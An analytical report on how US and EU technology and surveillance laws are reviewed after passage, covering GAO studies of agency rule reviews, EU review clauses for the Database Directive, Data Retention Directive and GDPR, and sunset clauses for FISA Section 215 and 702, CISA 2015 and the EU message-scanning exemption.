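Some members of Congress have tried to get the missing evidence. In 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Ro Khanna introduced a bill that would have the Department of Health and Human Services study the law's effects on sex workers' safety, housing and mental health. Supporters reintroduced it in 2022. In 2024, Warren's office was still writing to the health and justice departments about the proposed study, and cited a survey of 440 sex workers in which almost 80% had lost an account on at least one online platform. Campaign groups, including Fight for the Future (2025), have continued to publish their own assessments. A government study begun in 2018 could have recorded conditions before most of the changes took hold, but one begun now would have to reconstruct those conditions from memory and old records.

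### When agencies review their own rules

GAO has also examined agencies' own reviews of existing rules. For its 2007 study, nine agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. These agencies had issued almost 60% of all final federal rules in that period. The true number of reviews was higher because agencies did not always document informal ones.

GAO found that mandated reviews most often led to no change. Discretionary reviews, which agencies chose to start, more often led to action, such as amending the rule, issuing new guidance or conducting a further study.

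A mandated review that results in "no change" can mean that the rule is working, or that officials did a cursory review to meet a deadline. GAO's totals do not distinguish between the two, so they do not show that mandated reviews are a waste of time. Discretionary reviews are more likely to find something to fix, because agencies often start them after companies have complained or a technology has changed.

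Discretionary reviews were more likely than mandated ones to change a rule, but they were harder for outsiders to check. Almost all the agencies had standards for mandated reviews, while only about half had them for discretionary ones, and agencies documented mandated reviews more often. Businesses, academics and advocacy groups told GAO that they seldom knew reviews were happening.

Agencies named a lack of time and resources as the most serious barrier to reviewing rules, followed by others such as missing data and overlapping review requirements. Many lacked baseline data for rules they had issued years earlier. Agencies and outside groups suggested planning in advance what data a future review would need.

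### Why almost every review in 2014 led to a change

The follow-up study seems to contradict the first. In 2011 and 2012, President Obama issued executive orders requiring executive agencies, which answer directly to the president, to publish plans for reviewing existing rules and to report their progress. GAO found that 22 of these agencies had planned 665 reviews, and had completed and acted on 246 of them by the end of August 2013. Of these 246, 225 led to amended rules, 18 to other action and only three to no change.

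A likely reason these reviews were more productive than the earlier mandated ones is that, under the new orders, agencies chose which rules to review and picked ones they already meant to change. The mandate itself can't explain the difference, because a presidential order required these reviews too, which makes them mandated in GAO's sense.

Several of GAO's findings support this explanation. OMB had told agencies to include specific reforms in their plans, especially ones that would reduce the burden on businesses and the public, so many entries on the lists were proposed changes from the start. In 44 cases, agencies amended a rule in response to a new statute, so Congress had already decided on the change. Six of the nine agencies that GAO questioned in detail said they had drawn on regulatory work already under way.

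GAO's counting method does not explain why only three reviews found nothing to change. GAO left out reviews on which an agency had not yet taken final action, but it counted a decision to do nothing as final action. Such a decision requires no new rule, so these reviews should have been among the first to finish. The low count suggests that agencies seldom chose to review rules they expected to keep, or that they did not report reviews that led to no change.

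But some agencies did learn from their reviews. The Department of Transportation held a public meeting on how it judges whether companies are fit to hold special permits for hazardous materials, and decided to restructure the process based on the comments. The Environmental Protection Agency held workshops on a water-quality policy and concluded that it needed no revision. Inspectors at one transport agency identified 15 to 20 rules that caused repeated problems in the field, so choosing those rules for review, though still selective, is based on evidence.

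Selection therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though GAO did not record when each agency decided to make a change. Researchers could investigate this using the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly public list of rules under development. If an amendment was on the list before the review began, the agency had probably already decided to make it.

A high rate of change also doesn't prove that the rules improved. GAO relied on the results agencies said they expected and did not check whether they occurred. Agencies estimated dollar savings for only 38 of the 246 reviews and did not always explain how they made the estimates. One of the larger estimates was that removing requirements on hospitals and other health care providers would save more than $5 billion over five years, a forecast that would itself need to be checked later.

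Five of the nine agencies told GAO that they still lacked data on what their rules had achieved, and seven said that the staff who could do the analysis were also needed for other priorities. Transportation officials said, for example, that learning more precisely how people are injured in road accidents would require police officers to fill in longer forms.

### The FCC's recurring reviews

Congress requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to review its regulations for telecommunications providers every two years and repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. This gives the agency a specific question that suits an industry where new technology can quickly weaken a monopoly.

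The FCC is an independent agency, so the 2011 orders encouraged but did not require it to publish a review plan. It published one and told GAO that it had drawn on existing processes, including the biennial review. GAO found 32 completed FCC reviews, all of which led to changes in regulations. Thirty involved administrative changes, which together eliminated about 190 obsolete regulations. Twenty aimed to make rules more effective, and only one aimed to reduce burdens.

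These figures suggest that recurring reviews are good for removing obsolete rules. Removing them saves lawyers' time and makes the remaining rules easier to follow, but it changes little for consumers if nobody was applying the obsolete ones. GAO did not report how many of the 32 reviews resulted from the biennial requirement, so the figures cannot show what that requirement achieved on its own. They also don't show whether phone bills fell or service improved.

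Ordinary disruption can interrupt reviews even when they have a fixed schedule. The FCC never updated its plan, partly because of changes in its leadership, including a period without a permanent chair. The Federal Trade Commission's schedule is more flexible. It aims to review each rule about every ten years but does so sooner when the market changes. This suits fast-moving industries, as long as the agency notices the change and has the staff to respond.

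The rules the FCC removed included reporting requirements for international telephone traffic, which it considered outdated. If nobody used the reports, the FCC was right to relieve companies of the work. But officials who judge a reporting requirement only by its current use may stop the collection of data that a later evaluator would need as a baseline.

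## What European review clauses led to

GAO found that US agencies learned most from reviews they chose to start. Most EU laws instead have a review clause, which sets a date by which the European Commission must report on the law. The Commission usually does report, often late, but what happens to the law afterwards may have little to do with the report's findings.

### From review clause to new proposal

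The GDPR's review clause, Article 97, required the Commission to report to Parliament and the Council by May 2020 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments if necessary. It named two subjects for particular attention, transfers of personal data outside the EU and cooperation between national authorities, but not whether people had more privacy.

The Commission department in charge of the law then carries out the evaluation. In its guidance, the Commission advises waiting for at least three full years of data. A steering group from other departments oversees the work, and a contractor often collects the evidence. The department judges the law on the Commission's five standard criteria, including effectiveness and EU added value.

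Next, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board may check the draft. The Board had seven full-time members, four seconded from the Commission and three recruited from outside, according to *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018). In April 2016 the Board told the department evaluating the EU's nature protection laws that its draft needed significant improvement, including better support for the cost and benefit estimates. But the Board checked only full evaluations, not lighter reviews such as reports on how member states had implemented a law. These lighter reviews made up 84 of the 133 reviews in the auditors' sample.

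The Commission sends the report to Parliament and the Council, which can debate it but don't have to respond. If the Commission wants to change the law, it should prepare an impact assessment that builds on the evaluation, and then propose an amendment for the two institutions to negotiate.

In most fields only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so it decides whether to reopen a law that it proposed and evaluated itself. It has still published harsh reports on such laws, including its first report on database protection.

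### The database right

The 1996 Database Directive was meant to encourage investment in European databases and narrow the gap with the United States. It required each member state to write into national law a new right, usually called the sui generis ("of its own kind") right, for databases that took substantial investment to build but were not original enough for copyright. The owner of a company catalogue on CD-ROM, for example, could stop others from copying a substantial part of it for 15 years.

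The review clause required the Commission to examine periodically whether the database right had interfered significantly with free competition. The first report was due by the end of 2001, according to the *Database right case-law collection* compiled by IViR at the University of Amsterdam, but did not appear until December 2005.

The delay may have changed the evaluation's conclusion. The evaluation, the Commission of the European Communities' *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), relied on a commercial directory of databases from around the world.

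| Year | EU entries in the directory |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 |
| 2001 | 4,085 |
| 2004 | 3,095 |

A report delivered on time could have reported a 32% increase since 1998. By 2004 almost all of that increase was gone, and the evaluation concluded that the right's economic impact was "unproven".

Neither comparison gives a good estimate of the right's effect. The dot-com crash could have closed database companies after 2001 regardless of the law. The evaluation also used 1998 as its pre-Directive baseline, although member states were supposed to have the new rules in place by the start of that year. "Unproven" was therefore a fair description, and more accurate than "failed".

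The Commission also surveyed the industry and received 101 responses. Publishers argued strongly that the right was crucial to their business. The evaluation set out four options: repeal the whole Directive, withdraw only the new right, amend it, or leave everything as it was. It warned that repeal would probably meet "considerable resistance" from the database industry, and the Commission left the right unchanged.

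Thirteen years later, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) used the same directory, because neither the Commission's contractor nor the industry could suggest better statistics. The number of entries had risen sharply from 2004 to 2008, as databases moved online, and then fallen from 2011 to 2013. Of the database owners who answered a public consultation, 50.8% thought the right encouraged investment. This is weak evidence that it did, because owners benefit from the right and might be expected to defend it.

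The European Commission concluded that the Database Directive had brought national laws closer together, as intended, but that there was still no evidence the right it created had been fully effective in stimulating investment. It suggested that contracts might already give companies enough incentive to build databases. Even so, it called limited reform "largely disproportionate".

The review clause helps explain this, because it required the Commission to assess harm to competition. The Commission found no significant harm, so the right could pass the legislators' test without any proven benefit.

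The EU's Court of Justice had also removed much of the danger in 2004, a year before the Commission first reported on the law. It narrowed the law by ruling that money spent on creating data, such as drawing up the list of runners in a horse race, did not count as investment in a database. Companies whose data was a by-product of their main business therefore generally could not claim the database right.

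Legislators eventually acted too, through Article 43 of the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data. It provides that the right does not apply to data from connected products such as cars and industrial machines. EU Law Analysis (2024) points out that Article 43 did not expressly amend the Directive. The European Commission links its decision to revisit the Directive to its wider data strategy, and says the 2018 evaluation had shown that the Directive could be revisited to make data easier to use. That second evaluation therefore probably contributed to the change. But it had also found that most machine-generated data already fell outside the right, so Article 43 mostly removed doubt. The right still protects other databases, more than 30 years after the EU created it.

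### The data retention evaluation and the court

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telecoms companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years in case the police needed them. The records did not include what people said. Legislators planned for evaluation by ordering member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on police requests for the data, and by telling the Commission to report by September 2010.

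The Commission published its evaluation in April 2011. It found that authorities across the EU were requesting retained data more than two million times a year. It called data retention a valuable tool for law enforcement and recommended keeping EU rules but revising them.

The number of requests shows that police used the records, but not how many additional crimes they solved because of them. After Germany's constitutional court struck down the German retention law in March 2010, researchers could begin to compare the share of crimes solved there with the share in countries that kept their laws, although a year of data would have provided only limited evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected in May 2011 that the evaluation had not demonstrated that retention was necessary.

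The Commission had still not proposed its revision when the Court of Justice annulled the Directive in April 2014, in cases that began in Ireland and Austria. The court held that the Directive breached the rights to privacy and data protection because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, and did not adequately limit who could see the records. Bassini and colleagues cite the ruling as a sign of how much weight the court gives to data protection.

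Stronger evidence that retention helped the police would probably not have saved the Directive. The court accepted that retained data could be useful in fighting serious crime, but objected that the law covered too much and contained too few safeguards. A close evaluation of those safeguards, however, could have given the Commission three years to repair the law before the court ruled.

The annulment did not automatically abolish the national laws based on the Directive, and further court cases about them followed. The EU went more than a decade without a replacement. In 2025 the Commission began consulting on whether to propose one.

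### What the GDPR reports measured

The Commission issued its first GDPR report in June 2020, two years after the law began to apply. Bassini and colleagues describe the report as fairly positive. The Commission found that people knew more about their rights, that businesses had a single set of rules to follow, and that the law's approach did not impede innovation. It also found that enforcement across the EU needed to be more consistent.

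The 2024 report again credited the GDPR with giving people control over their data. It called for more consistent interpretation, stronger enforcement and better cooperation between regulators. It also recommended that national authorities give small companies more help with compliance and that the Commission continue its international work on data protection.

Bassini and colleagues consider both reports too qualitative to count as full evaluations under the Commission's own guidelines. They say the reports hardly address effectiveness and efficiency, and leave out research on innovation, particularly in start-ups. This criticism seems fair for the 2024 report, since several of the studies of trackers, apps and venture investment had appeared by then. It is less fair to the 2020 report, because legislators had set its deadline a year earlier than the Commission's guidance on data would allow.

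The finding about uneven enforcement led the Commission to propose a regulation in July 2023 on how national authorities handle cross-border cases. In its 2024 report, the Commission urged Parliament and the Council to adopt the regulation quickly, and they adopted it in November 2025. The new rules apply from April 2027, almost seven years after the report that prompted them.

This is the clearest example among the three laws of a review clause working as intended. The clause called for a review of cooperation between authorities, the report identified a problem with it, and the Commission proposed a remedy. The authorities could describe their own delays, so finding the problem did not require difficult statistics. A finding that the GDPR had reduced the number of European start-ups by a certain amount would have been far easier to dispute.

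### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, is a much broader revision with a weaker connection to the reports. It would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several other laws. The Commission said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of this fits the 2024 report's concern about small companies. But the recommendations that Bassini and colleagues summarise were mostly about helping companies comply and enforcing the law better. They did not include changing the definition of personal data, which the Commission's proposal would have done. The GDPR does not protect information that falls outside that definition. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that the Commission made the proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment, and describes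 a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the changes would weaken workers' data rights. Without a full official forecast, groups with a stake in the outcome, including the institute, are supplying much of the analysis.

The Omnibus at least includes a savings figure that evaluators can check after 2029. They would need to know what companies spend on compliance now, and they would need a separate measure of privacy to tell whether the savings came with a loss of privacy.

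The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They would instead clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, a technique that makes data harder to link to a person, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains.

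Parliament has not yet settled its own position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused by 7 December because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group. The GDPR's text on these points is therefore unchanged.

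### How well the review system works

The auditors' 2018 study shows how typical these cases are. It covered the four Commission departments responsible for the environment, for industry and the internal market, for home affairs, and for health. The auditors examined reviews from 2013 to 2016 and new laws from mid-2014 to the end of 2016.

| What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| New laws with a review clause | 32 of 34 |
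| New laws with no clause requiring member states to supply monitoring data | 9 of 34 |
| Reviews delivered late | 69 of 85 |
| Completed reviews with clear conclusions or next steps | 79 of 88 |
| Reports that drew a reaction from Parliament within six months | 17 of 77 |
| Reports that drew a reaction from the Council within six months | 27 of 77 |
| Impact assessments that ignored an earlier review for no apparent reason | 6 of 29 |

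Almost all the laws had a review clause, but many of the clauses were vague. One law might require a "review of all elements" and another a "report on the implementation and impact", and the three institutions had not agreed on what these terms meant. Timing was also inconsistent, with one law requiring an evaluation three years after it began to apply and another requiring a simpler report on implementation only after ten years. The Commission could satisfy many of these clauses by listing what member states had done.

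Missing data was a more serious problem. The auditors checked 80 completed reviews for this and found acknowledged data limitations in two-thirds of them. Some evaluators found ways around the gaps. The EU's law on environmental noise had no impact assessment, so its evaluators used the first round of noise maps produced under the law as their baseline. This was sensible, but it missed any changes that happened before those maps were made.

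Late reviews came on average just over a year after the legal deadline, and full evaluations came more than 16 months late, often because member states had been slow to apply the law or send information. Waiting for that information may improve a report. But the Commission rarely explained its delays to Parliament and the Council, so legislators could not tell whether a review was late for a good reason or had been neglected.

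The low number of reactions probably understates how much legislators used the reports. The auditors looked for reactions in the agendas and minutes of committees and working groups, and acknowledged that politicians might draw on a report later or in another setting. The Commission's own use of reviews was also improving. The share of impact assessments that followed the "evaluate first" principle rose from 50% in 2016 to 75% in 2017, according to Regulatory Scrutiny Board figures cited in the audit.

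In November 2013, a Commission review warned that the official test for vehicle emissions might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more on the road than the limits allowed. The auditors found that an impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions, published two months later, did not take the warning into account. In September 2015, the Dieselgate scandal revealed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Acting on the review might not have exposed the software, but it would have drawn attention to the gap between laboratory and road emissions.

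Despite these weaknesses, the auditors judged that the EU did better than most of its members. Research they commissioned on 32 countries, including all 28 member states at the time, showed that only 14 had a system with clear responsibilities and guidelines for reviewing laws.

### Forecasts that are hard to test

Evaluators also depend on what the Commission wrote before the law existed. Bassini and colleagues examined the impact assessments for the GDPR, the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online platforms handle illegal content and treat their users. They found that the Commission explained clearly which rights and interests it wanted to protect, but was much less precise about economic effects and often assumed that one step would lead to the next.

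For the DSA, the Commission predicted that clearer rules on illegal content would increase users' trust, leading them to spend more online, which would raise output and employment. The Commission modelled how higher spending would affect the wider economy, but it assumed the initial increase in spending, so the predicted growth is not evidence that the law would make anyone spend more.

The Commission also expected the DSA to save companies money by replacing differing national rules. It estimated the cost of complying with the new law, but not what the differences between national rules had cost each company or group of companies. If an evaluator now found that a platform spends a hypothetical €2 million a year on the DSA, they could not say whether the platform is better off, because nobody recorded what it spent before.

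Bassini and colleagues want the Commission to choose its indicators and start collecting data as soon as a law is in force. That would be a clear improvement, but it would be too late for a baseline, since companies may start changing their behaviour when legislators adopt the law or even earlier. They also warn that precise numbers can mislead where nobody can estimate an effect well, and recommend orders of magnitude instead. A target could be similarly rough, such as halving the time it takes to remove illegal content, and still be testable if someone had measured that time first.

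### When a report changed the law

In these three cases, reports with better evidence were not more influential. The 2005 database evaluation tested a stated economic aim against a count and reached the most damaging conclusion of all the reports, but the database right survived. The GDPR reports had much weaker evidence, yet one of them led to a new regulation.

Whether a law changed seems to have depended on who was ready to act. Publishers would have fought repeal of the database right, and no comparably organised group was pressing for it. The Commission supported faster handling of cross-border privacy cases and had a specific remedy to propose. The Court of Justice could act without a Commission report, because companies and campaigners brought it disputes and it had the power to narrow one law and annul another.

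Three laws are too few to establish a general rule, but measurement still matters because an evaluator without a baseline and a testable aim will often have to return a verdict of "unproven". Under a review clause, the law then stays in force. If the database right had been due to expire in 2005, publishers would have had to persuade legislators to renew it despite the same verdict.

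## What happened when technology laws reached their expiry dates

The database right stayed in force by default, whereas a law with a sunset clause lapses unless legislators renew it. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. It matters because legislation is hard to pass. In the United States, a bill needs the House, the Senate and usually the president, so any one of the three can generally protect a permanent law from repeal. Elbridge Gerry used this point to argue for expiry dates in the First Congress. But if a law has an expiry date, any one of the three can block its renewal.

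Expiry dates should also let legislators decide with more evidence, because they first vote when they know little about a law's effects and vote again after seeing them. If they passed the law in alarm after an attack, the alarm may have faded by the second vote. Gersen therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where the first judgement is likely to be wrong. If the first judgement was right, a second vote mainly adds a risk of error.

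Ranchordas (2016) goes further and recommends temporary and experimental rules that officials test and review systematically. An experimental rule might apply to only some firms or towns for two years, which would give evaluators a comparison group that an expiry date alone does not provide. Balkinization's *The Innovation State* (2015), a short statement of the argument, favours experiments when regulators are unsure which rules would work best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety.

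Other scholars doubt that the second vote is better informed. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen also accepts that legislators may scrutinise a renewal less closely than they did the original bill.

Legislators often add expiry dates for reasons unrelated to evidence. Expiry dates reduced the projected ten-year cost of the 2017 US tax cuts from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to figures cited in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Legislators also use expiry dates to win over opponents. To test whether this works, Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about a proposed law with no expiry date, an ordinary expiry date, or an expiry date that depended on an evaluation. The expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support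 conservative laws, but had no such effect on conservatives reading about liberal laws. The participants were members of the public, so legislators might respond differently.

### Four possible outcomes

An expiry date can lead to four outcomes, depending on whether the law continues and whether evidence about its effects influenced the decision.

| | The law continues | The law ends |
|---|---|---|
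| Evidence influenced the decision | Informed renewal | Informed expiry |
| Evidence had little influence | Automatic renewal | Accidental lapse |

Accidental lapses include cases where legislators knew the expiry date and most wanted to keep the law in some form, but they could not agree on the terms in time. Classifying cases takes some judgement, because legislators vote for several reasons at once and a single deadline can cover several powers.

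### Phone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let investigators obtain court orders for "any tangible thing" sought in a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. It was due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a Congressional Research Service analysis, lists six extensions that kept it in force until June 2015.

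In 2006 the government began using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). Congress had extended the law almost automatically four times between 2009 and 2011, while its largest use was secret. Members could read classified papers about the programme, but outside experts could not check the government's claims.

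The related "lone wolf" provision shows that Congress could renew a power with little regard for its results. The provision allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism without evidence linking them to a terrorist group or foreign state. In September 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that investigators had never used it. Congress kept extending it, along with Section 215, until 2020. An unused power may still be worth keeping for a rare case, but after several years its supporters should have to explain why.

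The 2015 deadline worked better. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The powers expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress revived them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and required each request to name a specific person, account, device or other identifier.

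This was an informed renewal after a one-day lapse. The leak and the board supplied the evidence, but the expiry date gave critics leverage. Without an expiry date, the programme's defenders in either chamber could have kept the old law by blocking reform.

The new law still let the NSA collect phone records in terrorism investigations, but on a smaller scale. If Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, the NSA could use an order naming Alice's number to get the records of both calls. In 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and it deleted three years' worth of records. It stopped the programme in early 2019.

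The oversight board reviewed the smaller programme in February 2020, three weeks before the next deadline. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. In one case the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened an investigation. The board's public findings did not show that the programme had come close to preventing a serious attack, though preventing even one could justify the cost.

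Congress then seems to have acted on this experience. On 11 March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 to end the phone-records power and extend the other expiring powers through 2023, as Taylor (2020) describes in *What Happened to FISA Reform?*. The Senate's 77-day stopgap, passed five days later, also left out phone records. Neither chamber's bill would have kept the power, so letting it expire was an informed decision. But the decision was easy, because the NSA had already given up the programme.

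The same deadline also ended powers that both chambers had voted to keep. The attorney general supported the House bill, but President Trump threatened to veto it and two senators to delay it. The powers expired on 15 March. Neither the Senate's stopgap nor the original House bill passed both chambers. The Senate passed an amended version in May, and in June the House asked for negotiations, which produced no agreement. Section 215's general power to obtain records and the lone-wolf provision therefore lapsed by accident.

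The general records power returned to its pre-2001 form. Investigators could again obtain records from only four types of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental companies, and needed specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power. However, Liu explains that they could still use the expired powers for investigations that began before the expiry date and possible offences that took place before it. A gradual lapse like this causes less disruption but makes the law's value harder to judge. An evaluator could not simply compare investigations before and after March 2020, because some of the later ones still used the expired powers.

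### Section 702 and the lapse that changed little

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government require US communications companies to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The programme also collects Americans' messages with those foreigners. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search for the Americans' messages.

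Congress had substantial evidence when it renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in April 2024. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the surveillance programme was highly valuable but created serious privacy risks, and a majority of the board recommended court approval for searches about Americans. Congress tightened the FBI's rules and renewed the law for two years, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The board's findings did not settle whether to require warrants, partly because legislators could agree about the programme's value and still disagree about how much intrusion it justified.

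In April 2026 Congress extended FISA Section 702 by ten days, and then by another 45. These extensions were too short to learn much about the programme. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Recording Law's *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote* (2026), and the authority lapsed the next day. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributed the lapse to inaction in Congress. Disputes over unrelated matters also complicated the vote. Nothing suggests that Congress had examined the programme and decided to end it, so this was an accidental lapse.

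Data collection under FISA Section 702 continued after the law reached its expiry date. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the scope of collection once a year, and that the law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out. The court last gave its approval in March 2026, so companies still have to hand over data, and the practical deadline is around March 2027.

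This arrangement protects intelligence work if Congress fails to renew the law in time. It also weakens the sunset clause, because the programme's supporters lose little at first from a lapse. Evaluators also cannot use the lapse to learn how well the country would manage without the programme, because the programme is still running.

By 4 December 2026 Congress had not restored the authority, although the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA had written in November asking it to. Supporters want to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are leading the push. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*,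 argues that the Democratic majority elected in November would probably reform the programme if Congress delayed the vote.

Both articles are critical of the plan, but their point about timing is important. The people voting will change between December and January, but the evidence will be much the same. Putting the renewal in the defence bill would also make the vote hard to interpret, since a legislator might support the bill for its military spending.

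### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the government. For example, a bank that finds malicious software on its network can describe it to other banks so that they can block it. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2025.

GAO published a favourable report on the law in July 2025, two months before it was due to expire. A sunset clause is supposed to bring evidence to legislators just before a vote, but a government shutdown began and the law lapsed. Congress revived it in November through a temporary funding measure, and it later lapsed again. Another extension kept it in force until the end of September 2026.

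The next renewal was even shorter. A new funding bill moved the law's expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The same bill extended a technology fund and a cybersecurity system for federal agencies, The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*. Legislators were voting mainly on whether to keep the government open, so these renewals were automatic.

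The law has support from the White House and much of industry. The main obstacle to renewing it is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Better evidence about sharing threat information would not resolve that disagreement. Paul can use the expiry date to seek a concession, much as critics of bulk phone-record collection did in 2015.

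A newer GAO report on AI and cybersecurity recorded experts' support for a long renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Bureaucracy Times complains that GAO did not mention the two lapses or the coming deadline. The omission weakens the report, because companies deciding whether to share information care about how long their legal protection will last.

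Banks, utilities and other businesses want the protections in the cyber threat-sharing law extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They are asking Congress to put the ten-year renewal in the defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

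Gersen offers a simple way to see what such groups gain from a longer term. If a law is worth v to a company each year, and a benefit one year later is worth only a fraction δ of the same benefit now, a permanent law is worth:

v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, a figure invented for illustration, a permanent law is worth 10v, a ten-year renewal about 6.5v, and the extension from the end of September to 11 December about 0.2v. A company should therefore lobby much harder for the ten-year renewal than for the short extension. But legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long one, because each deadline brings the lobbyists back. That gives them a reason to keep granting short renewals even when the evidence supports a long one. In this case, Paul's demand is a simpler explanation for the short extension.

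The calculation probably understates the harm of short renewals, because it counts each week of protection as equally useful. A company has to set up software, contracts and legal checks before it can share threat information regularly, and may not bother if its protection could end in ten weeks. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told The IT Nerd that short-term renewals were counterproductive, partly for this reason.

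Evaluators could use the two lapses to compare how many warnings companies shared before, during and after each one. A fall during the lapses would suggest that the legal protection mattered. If sharing did not fall, the result would be harder to interpret, since companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law. Neither result would show whether the warnings prevented attacks.

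### The internet tax ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, initially for three years. Its supporters wanted to protect a young industry. By 2003 Senator Frank Lautenberg was calling it a "supposedly temporary law" in a speech that Gersen cites. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in February 2016, as part of a trade law.

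Evidence on one of its main justifications was available by then. Some states had taxed internet access before 1998 and could continue to do so, so researchers could compare them with other states. In 2006 GAO found that these taxes had no statistically significant effect, at the usual 5% level, on whether households bought broadband. The effect was significant at the looser 10% level, but GAO warned that other differences between the states could explain it.

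That finding suggested that taxes were not a major obstacle to getting people online, though it did not prove that the ban was useless. Congress still extended the ban in 2007 for another seven years. By 2016, internet access was also no longer a young industry.

In practice, renewal of the ban was automatic. Customers and internet providers benefited from it, while states and cities lost revenue, a loss that never appeared in the federal budget. The expiry date forced the ban's beneficiaries to return to Congress every few years, but they were well organised and had a popular cause. Opponents had several chances to end the law and never had the votes. A sunset clause requires supporters to act to keep a law, but a strong enough coalition can do that whatever the evidence.

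### The EU's temporary rule on scanning messages

The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally prohibits messaging services from examining private messages. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material and attempts to groom children. The exemption was meant to last until August 2024, while legislators negotiated a permanent law.

The exemption required services to report on their scanning and the Commission to review the results. In its December 2023 review, the Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies had supplied figures in different forms, and many member states had provided incomplete information. Parliament and the Council still extended the exemption to April 2026, mainly because they had not agreed on the permanent law. Because the reporting duty had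 not produced enough evidence for an informed decision, the renewal was effectively automatic.

The exemption then lapsed in April 2026, again without a permanent law to replace it. In June the member states moved to revive it, which could backfire, according to Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). Parliament had earlier rejected a Council proposal to continue scanning without judicial review. It later accepted that requiring court involvement would be difficult and asked instead to exclude encrypted messages, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. On 9 July, Parliament voted for a more limited exemption, according to its press release *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

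The two institutions renewed the exemption within weeks. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the renewal on 23 July. The exemption now runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

The lapse was accidental in that both institutions wanted some form of scanning to continue. Parliament used the renewal to press for limits, which is a legitimate use of a sunset clause. But the arguments were about courts and encryption, and the basic questions of how many children the scanning helped and how many innocent people it wrongly flagged remained open.

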